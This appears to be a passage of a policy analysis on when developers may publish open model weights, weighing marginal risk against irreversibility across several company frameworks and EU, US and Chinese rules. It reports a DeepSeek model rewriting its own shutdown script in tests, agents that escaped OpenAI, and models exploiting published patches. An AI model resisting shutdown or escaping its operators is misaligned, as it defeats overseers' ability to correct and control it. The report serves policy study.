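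With the original false alarms, acting on the test is worth −1.1 for a four-month wait and 0.1 for a seven-month wait. The low and high ends of AISI's estimate therefore lead to opposite decisions in this example. A developer relying on a rival's future release should use a range of dates and count only releases that would happen regardless of its own decision.

The calculation assumes that defenders gain nothing from the extra months, but AISI regards the lag as time for them to prepare while dangerous abilities are still behind safeguards. Suppose defenders use a four-month delay to halve the rival's later harm. The rival would then cause 130 units of harm over the remaining 26 months, compared with 300 units in total if the developer publishes now. The release therefore adds 170 units, and acting on the test is worth 4.1, so the same four-month lag now supports heeding the alarm.

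There is some evidence that defenders can use such a period well. Fasano and colleagues say defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the vendor fixes it and users install the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned fixes in Firefox's public code into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly \$1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. A few months' warning would give a browser maker time to shorten the interval between publishing a fix and delivering it.

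An early release can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both could be right, because a large software company might gain from getting the model four months early, while a hospital with old equipment might need those months to protect itself.

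Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that withholding American models would achieve little because Chinese developers would supply the world instead. He wants American developers to publish safer alternatives. This argument supports a high $q$ for abilities that Chinese open-weight models already have or will soon gain, but much less so for abilities that none of them is close to having. A safer American model might reduce accidents among ordinary users, but an attacker could still download the more dangerous Chinese one.

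Publishing a model's weights can also help rivals release their own models sooner, because they can study the weights, train them further or learn from the model's replies. If a release brought forward by two months a more dangerous successor that causes 20 units of harm a month, it would add another 40 units. That is as much as the release itself adds when an equivalent model is four months away. Some of this could happen without published weights, since developers can also train on a hosted model's replies. But a developer that counts a rival's expected release in its favour should also ask whether its own release would speed up the rival's.

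## Which standard do developers and governments apply?

By December 2026, several developers had written down how they decide whether to publish a model's weights. Most consider both marginal risk, by comparing a new model with existing ones, and irreversibility, by treating weights more strictly than hosted access because nobody can recall weights once they are published. They differ over which standard settles the decision.

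Four cases come from the second half of 2026: a policy from Thinking Machines, Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights, a framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI (a social enterprise working on AI safety), and a policy from DeepSeek.

| | Thinking Machines (July) | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (August) | Concordia AI and Z.ai (November) | DeepSeek (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for extra testing | None; it tests every release | Strong hacking ability | Matching or beating the best closed models | Matching or beating the best open-weight model in a risk area |
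| Baseline | Existing open-weight models | None stated | Existing tools and closed models | The best open-weight model and leading closed models |
| Safety margin | Not specified | Not specified | Wider than for hosted models; no figure | "Sufficient" for frontier models; no figure reported |
| Who checks | The company and four outside testers | The company and selected security partners | The developer, plus outside auditors for the most capable models | An ethics committee of at least seven |
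| Effect on a release | None reported | Weights came two weeks later | None reported | None reported |

### Thinking Machines looks beyond the model

Thinking Machines asks whether a model is safe and whether the people who would face its misuse are ready. To judge safety, the company looks at which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. Readiness depends partly on whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have built AI tools for defence.

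At each step, the company intends to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Short of publishing the weights, it could offer monitored access through an API, let customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers, or give access only to vetted defenders. The argument for waiting is one of option value, since a model that is too risky to publish today might be safe to publish later, unchanged, if defences improve.

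Defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but every expansion of access also lets more people misuse them. Staged release reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The company adds that the stages must move quickly, or what defenders learn from one model will no longer be relevant.

For Inkling, however, the company relied mainly on marginal risk because the model wasn't among the most capable. It considered a reassuring comparison with existing open-weight models important but not enough on its own.

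The policy doesn't specify how quickly organisations should be able to patch their systems, how the company would measure this, or who would decide that they were ready. An outsider therefore couldn't show that the company had broken its own rule. The company published the policy after releasing both Inkling models, so it hasn't yet had to apply the readiness test to a model clearly more dangerous than its open-weight rivals.

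### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios, the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source maintainers' projects for bugs with a GLM model.

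Z.ai published the model's hacking scores at the start of the two weeks. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known flaws. On a test of turning flaws into attacks, it ranked third among the models Z.ai tried, behind those two. These scores explain why the company was worried, but they don't show what it learned during the delay.

There is little evidence about the delay itself. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped write, states that the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Its only source is Z.ai's statement of August 14, when the two-week delay had just begun. Outsiders can see that Z.ai gave access in stages, but this account doesn't show which safeguards the company tested, what it found, or what result would have made it keep the weights private.

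The later tests by Anthropic and Irregular suggest that the delay did not produce safeguards that hold up, though even a careful developer might have done no better in two weeks. The delay was therefore useful mainly if it helped defenders. In the invented example where a dangerous model causes 10 units of harm a month until defences catch up, a two-week delay prevents 5 units, and more if vendors use the time to fix flaws. Z.ai had flaws to report to vendors. It said that its models had found more than 1,000 of critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. But a fixed delay ends whether or not the repairs are finished.

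The GLM-5.3 case shows that concern about a dangerous ability can affect when a developer publishes weights and who gets access first. It is weaker evidence that such concern would stop a release.

### Lower thresholds for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.ai's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. It also recommends measuring what the model could do after a well-resourced group fine-tuned it, not just what it does as released.

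A developer that applied both adjustments carelessly could count the effect of fine-tuning twice. Suppose a model is dangerous if anyone can get it to solve 70 of 100 test tasks, and fine-tuning adds 15. The limit for the model as released is then 55. A model that solves 50 tasks as released and 65 after fine-tuning passes whether the developer compares 50 with 55 or 65 with 70, but it fails if the developer compares 65 with 55. The framework avoids this error when it states the lower threshold in terms of the model as released. There may be other reasons to lower the limit for the fine-tuned model, since more people can use published weights and nobody monitors that use.

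The framework does not give a numerical threshold. It relies on an overall judgement of where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the damage. The last is difficult for developers to judge because they can't choose which societies receive the weights. If companies in one country check orders for synthetic DNA, an attacker may be able to order from a country where companies don't.

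A model's position relative to the best closed models determines how much testing it gets:

- If it exceeds them, the framework recommends the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring.
- If it matches them, the developer follows standard evaluation protocols and shared safety guidance.
- If it is well below them, a simplified evaluation and self-governance are enough.

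The release decision depends on the remaining risk. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if the risk would be broadly acceptable even after someone removed the model's refusals or fine-tuned it for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, for example to vetted researchers or as a hosted service. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 resembles the yellow zone, although the framework appeared about three months later.

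The framework leaves out loss of human control over AI because, its contributors say, there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than keeping a model proprietary. They say they will add the category if the evidence changes. This reasoning applies the marginal-risk standard to a whole category of danger. It is hard to reconcile with the irreversibility standard, under which missing evidence is often a reason to test before release.

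### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This was a considerable change from a year earlier, when Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for releasing its V3.2 model without reporting any safety tests. As recently as July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had reportedly told investors that even the most powerful models would be open, according to *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* in the Russian newspaper AiF.

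DeepSeek's risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek compares models separately in each area. A model with a modest overall ranking can therefore face strict rules if it is unusually good at hacking.

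Let $c$ be the new model's capability in one risk area, $O$ that of the best open-weight model, and $F$ the world frontier. The three levels, as described in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, are:

- **L1, where $c < O$.** DeepSeek may offer the model online and publish its weights.
- **L2, where $O \leq c < F$.** Before any release, DeepSeek must compare the model's risks with its red lines (the outcomes it considers unacceptable), put strict safeguards in place and give explicit approval. To publish the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release.
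- **L3, where $c \geq F$.** DeepSeek must again analyse the red lines. It may not publish the weights unless it can show a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and those lines, and record this internally.

DeepSeek also applies some restrictions to models below the world frontier, but it starts from a presumption against publishing only for models at the frontier. If it can't show a margin, it may delay the weights, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. It decides on hosted access separately, so it could sell access to a model online while keeping the weights private. This applies the irreversibility standard in practice, because the same model faces a stricter test before a release that nobody can undo. As a result, Inc. Russia points out, business customers could become more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud service.

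A test by Concordia AI shows why separate approval makes sense. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. A developer that tested only the hosted service would have underestimated how often downloaded copies might behave this way. But turning off the filters is a less demanding test than malicious fine-tuning, and the press accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention malicious fine-tuning.

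Refusals also make the closed frontier hard to measure. DeepSeek uses leading closed models that are accessible through an API, and these may refuse dangerous tasks. When the non-profit SaferAI tried to run a hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7, the model refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish, according to The Next Web. If DeepSeek counted refusals as failures, it would set $F$ too low and place its own models in L3 too soon, making the policy stricter than intended. But the lower $F$ would be closer to what an attacker could get from the hosted model, unless the attacker had a better way around the refusals.

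An ethics committee of at least seven people, possibly including outside experts, oversees DeepSeek's policy, which the company will review at least once a year, according to Bnews's Vietnamese report *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. In a passage quoted in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Outsiders may be unable to check the safety margin, because DeepSeek has to document it only internally. OpenAI's secret thresholds for gpt-oss caused the same difficulty. When DeepSeek published the policy, it didn't identify any model whose weights it would withhold.

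### What European rules add

The EU's Code of Practice starts from absolute risk. Its safety chapter covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A developer who publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk must therefore still test it.

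The Code requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning well enough to keep the model's risks acceptable, given how the developer distributes it. A developer that publishes weights can't rely on filters or monitoring, so in practice it may have to show that the risks are acceptable even after someone removes the model's refusals.

A developer can skip independent outside evaluation for a particular risk if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The developer must find no new way for its model to cause serious harm, no material increase in scores on simple benchmarks, and no other difference likely to raise the risk. It must also know enough about the reference model, which is easier if that model's weights are public. The reference model can't itself be dangerous, so a developer can't justify skipping the evaluation by pointing to someone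 else's unsafe release.

The Code uses a much looser comparison for protecting weights from theft. A developer doesn't have to meet those security requirements if its model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can already download. This is marginal-risk reasoning, since a thief would gain little by stealing a weaker model. The exemption applies to the company's security, though, and doesn't determine whether the company may publish the weights.

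The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that, under EU rules, someone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk can become its provider. A company that greatly improves a downloaded model may therefore take on testing duties of its own. This partly addresses gains that the original developer didn't foresee, although criminals are unlikely to comply.

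A sample policy from METR (2025) shows how a company might put such requirements into practice. The company would run brief and full evaluations at set points, using state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins, and compare the results with predefined levels of risk. It would still have to decide how large the margins should be. Companies send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only summaries, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether the Code had changed a particular release.

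### Washington and Beijing

American rules are less consistent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which METR (2025) draws on in a later version of its sample policy, sets a pre-AI baseline for information hazards. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore discount information available in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot.

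Federal policy was inconsistent in 2026. In June, the government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's hosted models because of a suspected security risk. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. A statement that month reportedly said Chinese open-weight models would not face government testing.

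Under such an exemption, the government could still examine Chinese weights after publication, since anyone can download them. CAISI had already tested GLM-5.2, and the American and British institutes had tested Kimi K3. These tests can warn users and help defenders prepare, but they come too late to affect the release. An exemption would also make testing American models less useful, except for dangerous abilities that no Chinese model has. None of these federal actions set a capability threshold, a baseline or a safety margin for publishing weights.

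Chinese regulation had mostly covered public online services inside the country, according to Actualno. In September 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a new version of its AI safety framework, which warns that the most powerful models might bypass safeguards and resist being switched off. The framework also recommends that open-source developers and communities work together on rules for disclosing risks and prohibited uses. Those recommendations don't cover when a developer should keep its weights private.

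Chinese developers were still releasing open models in August 2026, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), although observers had predicted since DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that Beijing would eventually force them to become more closed. SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31, according to Actualno. Many of the other models may have been too weak to need much testing, and companies may have tested some without publishing the results.

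Alibaba and Tencent have taken another approach by releasing advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. This could let a company publish weights it would otherwise have to withhold. Its value depends on whether users can restore the ability, which is easier if training only suppressed it.

### A release schedule in return for legal protection

Some Americans want the government to encourage open-weight releases instead of restricting them. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes an antitrust safe harbour that would legally protect AI companies when they cooperate on matters such as security and the theft of their models. In return, companies that used it would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

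The proposal responds to the popularity of Chinese models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, they accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5% for American models. The Manhattan Institute argues that American companies release open weights too irregularly for other developers to plan around the releases. It wants the released models to be good enough to compete with Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. It accepts that few models may meet all these conditions.

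Whether any do depends partly on the existing Chinese models. Let $D$ be the capability judged dangerous, $m$ the safety margin and $O$ the best Chinese open-weight model's score. If usefulness and danger rose together, an American model with score $c$ would have to satisfy

$$O < c \leq D - m.$$

If the danger level is a score of 70 and the margin is 10 points, a new model can score at most 60. If the best Chinese model scores 50, a new model can score between 50 and 60 and still keep the margin. If the best Chinese model scores 62, a new model can't outscore it without cutting into the margin. The evaluator would then have to accept a smaller margin or block a model that might add little risk.

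A more useful model isn't always more dangerous, so an American model might beat a Chinese one commercially and still be safer. This is harder to achieve in programming than in medicine.

A schedule helps customers plan, but it could pressure evaluators to finish by a fixed date. The proposal's requirement that models pass before release is a safeguard only if the evaluator can delay the release. Legal permission to cooperate could let companies agree on safety measures instead of each citing the others' releases to excuse its own. An agreement among American companies would still leave Chinese developers free to publish their models.

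### Does rank decide the tests and danger decide the release?

Several of these policies use a similar two-part rule. The developer tests a model more intensively if it ranks high among existing models, and then publishes it only if the danger is acceptable in absolute terms. In symbols, the developer tests hard if $c \geq B$, where $B$ is the baseline model's capability, and publishes if

$$S_{\text{test}} + m < D,$$

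where $S_{\text{test}}$ is the best score the testers could elicit. Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework comes closest to this rule. DeepSeek's two upper levels also fit fairly well, since rank triggers the red-line analysis, and the weights of an L3 model then need a margin below the red line.

L1 does not fit, because a low rank is enough to allow publication there. Suppose the danger level is 70 and a new model can reach 75. If the best open-weight model scores 60 and the frontier is 72, the new model is in L3 and DeepSeek should withhold its weights. If rivals later publish a model that scores 80, the new model falls into L1 and DeepSeek may publish it, although it can still reach 75.

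This is reasonable under the marginal-risk standard, because attackers could already download something stronger. But one careless release can then loosen the rule for every later model. According to Inc. Russia, L1 models must still pass prescribed checks, which might catch some of them. Transformer argues for testing even models that are probably harmless, because otherwise developers may not notice when one becomes dangerous. People discovered only after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its original host eventually removed it, but copies kept circulating.

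The framework could miss the same model if closed models had reached 90, since 75 might then count as far below the frontier and get only a simplified evaluation. However, the framework also calls tests with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before publishing weights. Developers should find the danger if they include those tests in even the simplest evaluation.

Thinking Machines and OpenAI used almost the opposite rule. Both tested the worst-case abilities of models that were behind the best closed models, and both relied on comparisons with existing open-weight models when deciding to publish. Meta's 2025 policy on competitors went further and made the comparison part of its definition of a dangerous model. The EU Code starts with computing power rather than rank, then allows less testing if there is a safe reference model.

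Company policies in general don't follow the two-part rule either. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all the policies that METR studied in 2024 set capability thresholds, so a model's own abilities trigger stricter measures regardless of how it ranks against other models. It lists twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. The two-part rule thus appears mainly in two Chinese documents from late 2026, which aren't independent examples because both draw on red lines from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

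*Beyond the Binary* rejects comparison with models already available as a reason to release a new one. It proposes that developers justify each step towards openness through rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, not precedent. Under that rule, DeepSeek could not publish a dangerous model just because a rival had already published a more dangerous one.
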